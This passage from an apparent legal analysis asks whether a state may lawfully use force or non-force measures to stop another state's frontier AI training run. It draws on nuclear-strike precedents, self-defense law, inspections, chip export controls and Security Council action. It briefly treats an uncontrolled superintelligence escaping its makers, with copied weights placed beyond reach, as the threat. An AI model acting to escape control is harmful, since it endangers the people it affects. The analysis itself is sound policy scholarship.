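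O'Meara warns that the last window of opportunity may open long before the attack, which would remove most of the restraint that imminence is supposed to provide. AI is an extreme case. Stopping a project is easiest and least destructive before its owners have installed the chips, when a supplier can refuse to sell them and a missile would hit an empty hall. At that point nobody knows what the training run will produce. By the time tests of a finished system reveal something alarming, its makers may have copied the weights to another site, and destroying the data center would achieve little.

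State A therefore has to compare the day it first has good evidence of the danger with the last day on which a strike would still work. If the evidence comes first, State A may be able to strike lawfully between the two dates, and necessity will favor waiting until late in that period. If the evidence comes only after a strike would no longer work, no strike would be both justified and useful.

The order of the dates is not fixed. Developers can test a partly trained system, so some evidence may appear before the training run ends. But State A would have to get those results from spies or from State B itself. If State B offered to share them, State A would have an alternative to force.

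It could instead argue for a lower standard of evidence. In 2005 Bethlehem suggested that states facing a catastrophic attack with weapons of mass destruction should begin to look beyond imminence to what is reasonably foreseeable. A British parliamentary committee thought the concept of imminence might need to be reassessed but urged the government to be very cautious, because states could abuse a looser rule to pursue their national interests.

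The Chatham House principles did not go as far as Bethlehem had suggested. Wilmshurst writes that a "fatal flaw" of preventive force is that no one can judge afterward whether it was lawful, because the threat had not yet materialized. An early strike on an AI project would have the same flaw, because if State A destroyed a half-built data center, no one would ever find out whether the system would have been dangerous.

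State A has more legal freedom to act early if it does not use force. It does not have to prove that an attack is imminent before it opens negotiations or, unless a treaty obliges it to sell, stops chip exports. It therefore has good reason to take such steps while the evidence is still weak. If it ignored them for years and then struck, it would struggle to convince anyone that it had treated force as a last resort, even if no alternatives remained by then.

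### Which state may act

Under Principle 2, the threat must be to the defending state itself. Wilmshurst treats this requirement as part of necessity and says it covers indiscriminate attacks as well as attacks aimed at that state. An uncontrolled superintelligence that endangered all of humanity would resemble an indiscriminate attack. If it counts as an armed attack at all, as assumed here, each of the nearly 200 states it threatened could say that it was defending itself.

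Lowe's question about who needs to act would limit which states could justify a strike. He asked whether another state is able and willing to deal with the threat, and actually intends to. State B is the obvious candidate, because it can switch off the machines without using force against another country. The Chatham House principles set a similar limit for armed groups. If a group's attack is imminent but has not begun, the state where the group is based may deal with it in its own way, and other states may step in only in "the most compelling emergency". If a private company were running the project, State B's regulators would have a strong claim to act first.

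State B might refuse, or might be unable to control the company. Some governments and scholars hold that a victim may then act against a non-state attacker on the host state's territory. O'Meara finds too little state practice to call this established law and notes that France rejects it for cyber operations. The difficulty is smaller if State B's own government runs the project, because there is no separate private attacker.

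Once State B has refused, any state with suitable missiles could claim the right to strike. Lowe's approach prevents some needless attacks, since State A would not need to bomb a building that an ally was about to disable. It also keeps governments from using another state's mere ability to act as an excuse for not acting themselves.

The necessity test does not stop the most alarmed government from deciding for everyone. Suppose 20 states could carry out the strike, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a deadly one. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 64 percent. Real governments share intelligence and would not err independently, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, when many states hold the same right, a harmless project is safe only if all of them judge it correctly.

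This is a good reason to give the decision to the Security Council. Sir Adam Roberts wrote in his questionnaire answer that no other body has an undisputed right to authorize force against a state before it attacks. Under Principle 7, the Council may deal with latent threats as well as actual ones, so it could act on a project years before self-defense became available. Its members could also compare evidence from several governments, which would make it harder for one country's mistake to start a war.

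The United States or China could veto any Security Council resolution against a project on its own soil. Roscini argues that the Council suspends the right of self-defense only when it takes measures that are effective in maintaining peace and security. A deadlocked Council takes no such measures, so State A would keep whatever right it had.

But a veto cannot give State A a right it did not already have. If the danger was still too distant for self-defense, State A needed the Council's permission, and without it the strike is unlawful. If it is intolerable that one government could block action against a threat to everyone, that is a reason to change the Council's powers or voting rules, but it does not show that present law lets each state act in the Council's place.

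Even if a veto were certain, State A might still have to take the matter to the Council. O'Meara counts effective Council action among the alternatives to force, though he considers it perhaps unrealistic against cyberattacks because they happen so fast. State A, however, has weeks. It could present its evidence at an emergency meeting and ask State B to pause the run, which State B could do without a resolution. A public warning might lead State B to speed up the run or move copies of the weights, and solid evidence that it would do so could justify State A's silence. Without such evidence, State A would lose little by requesting a meeting, and it would be hard to call a strike the last resort if State A had never asked State B to stop.

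## Strikes on nuclear facilities as precedents

Iranian drones damaged data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, but no government is known to have attacked one to stop the training of a dangerous AI. The closest state practice is attacks on nuclear facilities. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026.

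Strikes on nuclear facilities can shape customary law only if governments believe that the law allows them, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Other governments' reactions to a strike therefore matter as much as the strike itself. Most of the legal argument over these strikes has been about imminence, with less about necessity and very little about proportionality.

### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli F-16s bombed and heavily damaged Osirak, a nearly finished reactor outside Baghdad. By most accounts the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel called it anticipatory self-defense. Iraq was due to fuel the reactor soon, and a later bombing could have spread radioactive material over the city.

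The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981). In the preamble, the Council noted that Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Iraq had accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries them out, had testified that Iraq's safeguards were working satisfactorily. Israel had not joined the treaty.

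All of this concerns whether Israel had another way to deal with the reactor, which inspectors were already watching, rather than how soon Iraq might have attacked. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that Israel had violated the Charter because it had failed to exhaust peaceful means. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes another part of the American position, that one state's capacity to destroy another is not by itself a sufficient basis for defensive force. The amount of force was hardly at issue, since Israel had hit one site in one raid.

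Israel's defenders can reply that inspections are an alternative to force only if they are likely to work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons program in Iraq that earlier safeguards had missed. But Iraq built up most of it after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi weapon or persuaded Saddam Hussein to pursue one in earnest. Israel's claim of necessity was weak given what the Security Council knew in June 1981.

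### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a suspected reactor at Al-Kibar in Syria, and there was little public outcry. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, attributes this to secrecy on both sides. Israel did not announce the attack, and Syria had never reported the facility to inspectors. The secrecy also left no reliable public count of casualties.

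Gill does not think the silence changed the law. Silence is not *opinio juris*, and Israel did not claim at the time that states have a right to destroy one another's weapons programs, so other governments had no such claim to accept. Most lawyers also treat the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside even by agreement, so a new exception would need the support of nearly all states.

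The muted reaction suggests that governments sometimes tolerate a strike without a legal basis. Gill lists Al-Kibar as possibly excusable, along with the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's use of force over Kosovo in 1999. He argues that in each case a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible and the force went no further than the emergency required. He thus treats necessity and proportionality as conditions for excusing a strike that has no legal basis.

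It is hard to check whether Israel met the condition about negotiations, because it did not take its evidence to the IAEA before bombing the Syrian reactor. Israel has a better case on restraint, since it hit one site and stopped. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor.

State A could not expect the same silence after bombing State B's data center. Customers would notice a large commercial site going offline, and State B would have good reason to complain if it had broken no treaty.

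### Iran, June 2025

Israel's attack on Iran was far larger. Early on June 13, 2025, some 200 aircraft, along with drones launched from inside Iran, struck nuclear sites, missile facilities, radar stations and airfields. The attack also targeted nuclear scientists and senior commanders. On June 22 the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later.

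The Israeli government said Iranian missiles had killed 24 civilians in Israel by June 17. Iranian officials later put Iran's death toll at more than 1,000. Security Council Report (2025), an organization that follows the Council's work, says the IAEA found normal radiation levels outside two of the sites Israel had hit by June 17.

American and Iranian negotiators had been meeting since April, and a sixth round of talks was due in Oman on June 15. Michael Schmitt's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Lieber Institute, 2025) quotes President Trump saying beforehand that an Israeli attack "would blow it". Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and Israel struck on the 61st.

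In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025), Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, told the Security Council that the operation was a measure of last resort, taken in the last window of opportunity after diplomacy had proved ineffective. He did not explain why the round of talks due two days after the operation began was hopeless. The letter does not mention Article 51. On the amount of force, Sa'ar wrote only that Israel was obeying the law of armed conflict, which is *jus in bello* and does not address the *jus ad bellum* limit.

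The American letter was more careful. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), Dorothy Shea invoked the collective self-defense of Israel and reported "necessary and proportionate action" solely against Iran's nuclear program. She wrote that peaceful measures had been exhausted because Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith or to stop enriching uranium beyond civilian needs.

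Lawyers disagreed about whether necessity or proportionality was the harder test to meet. Schmitt thought it was necessity. He found Israel's compliance with proportionality self-evident because it had chosen targets that would reduce Iran's ability to build and use a nuclear weapon or to retaliate. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, took nearly the opposite view in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025). They treated the operation as part of a war that Iran had been waging through armed groups since 2023. This made some defensive force easy to justify, but the sharp escalation still had to be explained. Gill thought the operation failed both tests. He considered the bunker-buster bombs, the killing of leaders and scientists, and the demand for unconditional surrender clearly excessive if the aim was to degrade the program and bring Iran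 back to negotiations.

These writers judged the same bombing against different things: a future nuclear attack, the fighting already under way, and a bargaining aim. State A would face the same choice about what to judge a strike against.

Schmitt thought a lawyer could reasonably argue either side on necessity. The scheduled talks suggested Washington still saw some hope in diplomacy, unless the meeting was a ruse. The day before the attack, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. That finding had to go to the Security Council and might have led to further diplomacy, but Iran had responded by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location". Schmitt also thought the gravity of a nuclear threat gave Israel more leeway.

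Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer quoted in Al Jazeera's *Are Israel's attacks against Iran legal?*, could not see how force was the only option that day. In *JUSTICE* (2026), Steven Zipperstein and Andrew Tucker reply that no critic has presented a credible alternative that would have removed the threat with less harm to Iran. But a state that uses force has to show that it had no alternative, and critics did name one, the meeting in Oman. Daniel Meron, Israel's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, makes a better argument in the same issue. He writes that Iran was speeding up its work on weapon components and dispersing them to several sites, some underground. If so, even a short delay could have made a strike much less effective. Outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind this claim.

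Cohen and Shany give other reasons for the date of the attack. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses the previous October, and Hezbollah, Iran's main ally among the region's armed groups, was too weak to retaliate in force. Israel's defense minister said that Iran was "more exposed than ever". These facts made an attack easier and safer for Israel, and perhaps less bloody, but they do not show that Israel had no choice.

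Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the attack, while France, Germany and the United States reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The reaction was more favorable to Israel than in 1981, but endorsing a state's right to self-defense in general does not mean accepting that this operation was necessary.

### The 2026 war

Talks resumed in February 2026. Before any new attack, Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman concluded in Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026) that the United States could not lawfully strike Iran again. Washington was still negotiating, so it evidently did not regard the talks as futile. They added that even a genuine deadlock would not have made force necessary unless Iran also had a weapon and a clear intention to use it.

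On February 28, Israel and the United States attacked Iran. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck almost 2,000 targets in the first few days. Hours before the attack, according to Middle East Eye, Oman's foreign minister had said Iran had agreed never to possess nuclear material that could make a bomb. The Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week.

Finucane wrote in March that the war had killed more than 1,000 people, including about 170, most of them children, in a school that American missiles hit. By late April he put the death toll in the thousands.

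The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), sent to the Security Council, uses the words "necessary and proportionate" but does not explain why the force was proportionate. In it, Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote that the United States had once again attempted and exhausted peaceful measures. He listed the aims as protecting American forces, allies and partners, and keeping commerce moving through the Strait of Hormuz. In June 2025 the United States could claim that it had struck only three nuclear sites. The 2026 aims are so broad that almost any Iranian military target is relevant to them, which makes it hard to say how much force would be too much.

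Israel sent its own letter the same day. Sa'ar argued that Iran's nuclear and missile programs would soon have advanced too far for defensive action to work (Meletis 2026, *The attack on Iran at the UN*). He had made much the same argument nine months earlier.

In April the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, offered a broader defense in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argues that the war continued an armed conflict that had never ended, and that a state need not reassess necessity and proportionality while a conflict is under way. Even if it must, he thinks the attack meets both requirements, because a state facing repeated attacks may use enough force to end the conflict decisively.

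Finucane replies in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026) that the speech Rubinstein cites made a narrower point. In that speech, Brian Egan, an earlier legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state already lawfully fighting an armed group need not show again that each attack is *imminent*. The same year, the US government stated that necessity and proportionality still limit force in an ongoing conflict when that force could affect other states' rights.

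Finucane has the stronger argument. On Rubinstein's theory, one exchange of fire could free a government from the tests of necessity and proportionality for years. The late Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, did hold that the two tests apply only to the decision to begin defensive force, and Cohen and Shany concede that state practice generally seems to support him. But even while defending Israel's 2025 operation, they preferred to apply both tests throughout a war. Schmitt would apply them again whenever a conflict changes markedly after a lull.

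Other governments reacted to the 2026 attack more mildly than most international lawyers did. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), by Shany and Cohen, surveys the responses. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand backed its aims without judging its legality. Spain and Italy called it unlawful, France criticized its legality but blamed Iran for the escalation, and China and Russia condemned it. Belgium's foreign minister said the conduct of the operation did not comply with international norms, but that the operation was justified for global security.

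Shany and Cohen see two older ideas here. One is that a use of force can be illegal but legitimate. The other is a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, under which a state's survival could override its legal duties. They consider both open to abuse. Neither would help State A much, because sympathy for the attackers depended heavily on Iran's conduct, and State B has done nothing similar. Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January. Once the war began, it also attacked its neighbors, and the Security Council soon condemned those attacks.

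### How much time the strikes bought

A strike that only delays a program may still be necessary if the delay gives other measures time to work. The June 2025 attacks achieved some delay. Trump said that they had "obliterated" the nuclear sites, and shortly before the 2026 war Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not enriching uranium. Shany and Cohen write that by all accounts the attacks had set the program back. Governments and experts have not agreed on how long the delay was, but eight months later both attackers said they had to go to war again, partly over the same program.

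If the 2025 strikes set Iran back a long way, the United States and Israel still had time for diplomacy in February 2026, when they struck again. Shany and Cohen, who had defended the first operation, found the second harder to justify for this reason. If the 2025 strikes achieved little, the claim that force would solve a problem that talks could not looks weaker for both years. The two governments could reply that Iran was rebuilding quickly and that each strike was necessary at the time, but they would then have to explain why a third would not be needed in another year.

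Rubio gave an unusually definite estimate of how long Iran could still be stopped. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a post on a Duke University blog defending the war, quotes him as saying that Iran would cross a "line of immunity" in about a year to a year and a half, when it would have too many missiles and drones for anyone to stop it. The post treats this as evidence of a last chance to act, but the estimate also suggests that Washington had months left to negotiate. Although every new missile would have made a later campaign more dangerous, that does not show that this was the last chance to act.

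The strikes also damaged two alternatives to force, inspections and negotiations. After the June attacks, Iran expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and the agency can no longer say for certain where some 970 pounds of highly enriched uranium is. If bombing drives inspectors out, the attacker is poorly placed to cite their absence as a reason to bomb again. A government also has less reason to negotiate if it expects to be bombed during the talks. According to a United Nations record, Iran's delegate told the Security Council that the United States had betrayed diplomacy for the second time during negotiations.

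The 2026 war does not seem to have settled the matter either. When the Council met in July after renewed clashes between the United States and Iran, speakers urged both sides to carry out a recent peace deal (United Nations, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*, 2026).

### How far the comparison reaches

Nuclear programs and AI projects both use equipment that also has peaceful purposes. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a cluster that trains a dangerous system can also train harmless ones. But experts can estimate how close a nuclear program is to a weapon. Iran had uranium enriched to 60 percent, a weapon typically uses about 90 percent, and inspectors could weigh the stockpile. There is no agreed way to measure how close an AI project is to a dangerous system. State A might know how many chips State B has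 and how long they have been running, but it could not work out from those figures at what point the system would become uncontrollable.

Intentions are hard to establish for both nuclear and AI programs. Israel relied heavily on decades of Iranian threats to destroy it, and Schmitt thinks that a government making such threats should bear the risk of being taken at its word. State B has made no threats, so if State A fears hostile use, it has much less evidence than Israel had.

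If State A fears that State B will lose control of its AI project, State B's intentions hardly affect the danger, but they matter a great deal to whether a strike is necessary. Israel's ambassador in Washington thought talks with Iran were useless because, he said in 2025, Iran had no intention of drawing back its nuclear program. State B would want to stop a run that it believed could escape its control, so State A would find it harder than Israel did to argue that diplomacy was hopeless.

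The argument that applies best to AI projects is that a state must strike before it loses the chance. Israel bombed Osirak before Iraq could load the fuel, and it said in 2025 that Iran's weapons work was moving out of reach. State A could likewise say that it had to act before the training run ended and someone copied the weights. It might have much less time than Israel did, since copying a file may take hours while digging a bunker takes months or years.

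The ease of copying weights also makes a single, contained strike like the one on Al-Kibar less likely. Iran's missing uranium is the closest nuclear parallel to a hidden copy of the weights, because it survived the destruction of the plants that made it. But a company can copy weights, unlike uranium, and keep them at several sites. State A might have to choose between accepting a partial result and bombing one site after another, as Israel and the United States did when they returned to strike Iran again. A court would then judge the proportionality of the whole campaign.

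No AI treaty gives inspectors a right to enter State B's data center. This helps State A because State B could not point to working safeguards, as Iraq could in 1981. But because State B has made no commitments, no international body could find it in breach of them, as one did with Iran in 2025, and State A would lack the kind of evidence that finding gave Israel. State A also could not argue that inspections had failed, since no one has tried them there. It would need to show that State B had refused inspections or that there was no time to arrange them.

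Governments ran the nuclear programs that these strikes targeted, whereas a private company may own State B's data center. Private ownership gives State A more alternatives to force, because State A may have leverage over the owner, its investors or its suppliers even if State B's government will not listen. Private ownership also makes it harder to describe the bombing as defense against State B. A commercial data center may be serving thousands of businesses while it trains the dangerous system, whereas Osirak had not yet begun to operate when Israel bombed it.

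The legal argument the United States now prefers helps State A least. Rubinstein expressly declines to rely on imminence and justifies the 2026 war on the ground that a conflict was already under way. State A cannot use this argument because it is at peace with State B.

A footnote in Rubinstein's memorandum would help State A more. He writes that, in practice, the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack comes before a hostile government has the bomb. State A could make the same argument about a superintelligence. But Rubinstein was describing a "self-avowedly hostile actor", and in 1981 his own government joined in condemning Israel for bombing an unfinished reactor.

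## Ways to stop an AI project without force

State B's government could end the training run by ordering the company to stop. State A can take measures ranging from a private warning to a ban on chip exports, and it can ask other states to join in. A strike is unlawful if any of these measures is practical and likely to work in the time left. Slow measures therefore stop counting as alternatives to a strike as the run nears its end.

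### The host state

Most frontier AI projects belong to companies, which in law are non-state actors. Principle 6 of the Chatham House principles sets conditions for using force on another state's territory in response to an attack by non-state actors there. The attack must be large-scale. It must be evident that the host state is unable or unwilling to deal with the attackers, that outside force is necessary, and that the host will not consent to it. The defending state may use force against the host's government only as far as needed to avert the attack. Wilmshurst adds in the commentary that it must first be clear that law enforcement would not be enough.

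State A would struggle to show that law enforcement is not enough. Unlike a terrorist group hiding in mountains that its host's army cannot reach, a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts stays in one place. A government in control of its territory can send the police there or have the utility cut the power. State B is therefore more likely to be unwilling than unable to stop the project, unless its law gives no official the power to order a halt.

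The Chatham House participants accepted few excuses from host states. Lowe wrote that a state unable to stop attacks from its territory must still take reasonable steps against them, and that a state which refuses an offer of foreign troops must find another way to meet that duty. Berman counted a state that claims to be willing but does nothing as unwilling, but also thought the first step must be to call on the host state to act. Colin Warbrick, then a law professor at Durham, expected that force against a state not responsible for the attackers would rarely pass the necessity test.

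The "unwilling or unable" doctrine is disputed. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, follows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in tracing it to the law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war and states that stay out. South Africa relied on the idea, openly or by implication, for attacks in Zambia in 1980, as did Israel in Lebanon in 1981, Turkey in Iraq in 1996, and the United States in Pakistan in 2011, when it killed Osama bin Laden. Wilmshurst reads the *Congo v. Uganda* judgment as implying that a host state's unwillingness to stop an armed group does not create a right of self-defense against that state, but as leaving open what the victim may do about the group.

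Terranova would drop the word "unable" where the threat comes from AI. The worry is that the poorest countries will be the least able to stop armed groups from using AI weapons on their soil, and would lose the protection of their borders as a result. That would matter to State A if State B were a small country hosting a foreign company's chips, but most frontier projects are in rich countries, where the argument would be about willingness. Lawyers usually judge a host by its record, such as its response to earlier attacks. A first training run of this kind would have no such record, so the best evidence would be State B's answer to a specific request.

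### The American order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the US government sent an export control directive to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, and it announced the shutdown the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

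The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30 after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

The two sides disagreed about the reason. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. It understood the government to be worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Whoever was right, a government took two of the world's most advanced AI systems out of public use in about a day, against their maker's wishes.

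However, the order restricted access to Anthropic's finished models and did not stop the company from training new ones. Such a restriction would be little help if the danger began during training. The US government was also acting on its own concerns about an American company, and a request from a rival state would probably have met more resistance.

State B's officials might also lack the legal power to halt a run. An analysis in Just Security argues that mandatory licensing of AI models in the United States would need a statutory basis, without which courts would quickly block it. Informal pressure has still achieved a good deal. On June 26 OpenAI, another leading American developer, confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration. The Center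 for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting review process "voluntary" in name only.

If State B's government had similar influence over its companies, it could probably stop the run within days once State A persuaded it to.

### Warnings, talks and promises

A state can deliver a warning within hours. The warning can name the site, set out the evidence and ask for a pause. It would also supply the kind of complaint that the judges in *Oil Platforms* looked for and did not find. If the danger is loss of control, State B has its own reasons to take the warning seriously.

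The main obstacle is distrust. If State A has its own AI companies, State B may suspect that the warning is a trick to let them catch up. State A could respond by pausing its own comparable projects for as long as State B pauses the project in question. State B might then believe the warning, because State A would be making a real sacrifice. If State A considers the danger grave enough for war, it could hardly argue that this sacrifice is too great.

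There is no public record of one government asking another to halt a training run, so the lack of successful requests does not show that asking fails. The leaders of the two main AI powers meet in person. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that when President Trump left for Asia on November 16, 2026, he expected to see Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

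If State A fears that State B will use an AI system against it, State A might accept a credible promise that State B will not. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise to its adversaries. Breaking a public commitment would damage the government's reputation. But powerful AI might offer gains large enough to outweigh that damage, and the officials who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Firmer guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate its rivals, depend partly on technology that does not exist.

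Patell and Guest are more hopeful about ordinary conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance. A promise then only has to make the rival confident enough not to start a war. Promises do not help with loss of control, because State B cannot promise that a system it does not control will behave well.

### Inspection

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways one government could check another's AI work. Some need no new technology, such as interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting data centers. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start these inspections at once if the host let the inspectors in.

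Finding out what the chips are computing is much harder. One method is to have data centers log their work and then rerun part of it in a facility both sides trust. Another is to limit the data connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but not for a large training run. A third is to add a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to check how it is being used. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of this third method in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They judged that most of the methods they reviewed would first need years of research.

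In the last weeks, State A needs to know only that one data center has stopped, and inspectors on site can tell whether the machines are running. A pause that State A can confirm is a far more modest goal than an agreement covering all of State B's AI work.

But the company could move the run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart warn that several smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might carry out a large training run together. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret buildings. State A cannot start that tracking when the run is two weeks from finishing.

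### Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China and restricts sales of the machines needed to make them. Of the measures available to an outside state, these controls are the best evidence of how pressure can affect another country's AI industry.

Export controls have held back China's chip production by several years. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia, its American counterpart. Huawei's best chip has roughly a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power is about 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye put Huawei around four years behind and expect it to stay there until 2030. They attribute much of the gap to controls on lithography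 machines, which print circuits onto silicon. China will probably not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

The gap between Chinese and American data centers is smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In August 2024, the world's largest site had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. By this measure, China is a little over two years behind.

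The gap between the finished models is even smaller. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's best models were several months or more behind the American ones. He also said that limited capital constrains Chinese labs, so the controls do not account for all of this lag.

Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage by smuggling chips in and renting others abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the capacity rented abroad at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

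On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to close the rental loophole. Tang reports that the new rule requires overseas data centers serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It is too early to know how well the rule works. A government can also undo its own controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

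Chip controls can slow a country's AI industry, but they have not stopped it from building advanced models. They also don't affect chips that are already installed, so if State B's data center is full, State A can't stop this training run by refusing to sell more. But if the project rents some of its computing power abroad, the provider can cut off that access in a day, and State A might be able to order the provider to do so.

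### Sanctions and countermeasures

Sanctions restrict trade, finance or travel to change a government's or a company's behavior. They are usually lawful if no treaty forbids them. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that no state has to keep trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. Sanctions are slow, and years of heavy ones did not stop Iran from enriching uranium.

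A private AI company may give way sooner than a government would if State A threatens to shut it out of State A's large market. The threat could work in a few months if that market is important to the company. It is unlikely to work in two weeks if the company expects the finished system to make it the most valuable business in the world.

Countermeasures let a state break one of its own obligations, such as a promise in a trade treaty, to make another state obey international law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The other state must already have broken an international obligation. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

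State B may have broken no rule, since no treaty restricts its AI work. State A could rely on a state's duty to prevent attacks from its own territory. Berman wrote that a state which refuses to act against terrorists becomes a wrongdoer toward the states they threaten, and State A could say the same of a government that ignores a well-founded warning about an AI company. But under the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. To take countermeasures before a catastrophe, State A would therefore have to argue that State B had a separate duty to regulate the company beforehand.

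### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can call for a pause, demand inspections and impose sanctions that every state must apply. It can also act quickly. It adopted a resolution on the attacks of September 11, 2001, the next day, and condemned Israel's raid on Osirak twelve days after it happened.

The obvious weakness of the Security Council is the veto. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, and either country can block a resolution. The Council has a better chance of stopping a project elsewhere, though a permanent member might still protect a friendly host country or one of its own companies.

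Even a permanent member cannot veto an emergency meeting of the Security Council, because the decision to hold one is procedural. Other governments would hear State A's evidence there and could put pressure on State B themselves.

### Two years, six months and two weeks

The times below are rough estimates based on these examples, for a case where State B is suspicious of State A but not at war with it.

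| Measure | Time it needs | When it would still help |
|---|---|---|
| Order from State B's government | Hours or days, once it decides | Until the run ends |
| Warning and request for a pause | Days | Until the run ends |
| Negotiated limits on AI work | Months or years | Two years before; perhaps six months |
| Promises of restraint | Months or years | Two years or six months before, against hostile use only |
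| On-site inspection | Days or weeks, once State B agrees | Six months before; at two weeks, to confirm a pause |
| Technical checks on what chips compute | About two years or more | Two years before, if work starts at once |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Several years | More than two years before |
| Controls on chip sales | A year or more | Before the chips arrive |
| Cutting off rented computing power | Days | Until the run ends, if the project rents abroad |
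| Sanctions | Months or years | Two years before; perhaps six months against a company |
| Countermeasures | Days to begin; months to work | After State B breaks an obligation |
| Security Council resolution | Days or weeks without a veto | Until the run ends |

Two years before completion, State A still has nearly every option short of force. The chips have probably not arrived, so a supplier can still refuse to sell them, and there is time to negotiate limits and develop ways to verify compliance. A strike at this stage would fail the necessity test even if State A were certain of the danger.

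At six months, the chips are probably in place or on their way. State A can still press for inspections, threaten the company's foreign business and take its evidence to the Security Council. None of these is sure to work, but State A has time to try several at once and still strike later if they fail. MIRI's draft treaty proposes a sequence of steps, though State B has not agreed to it.

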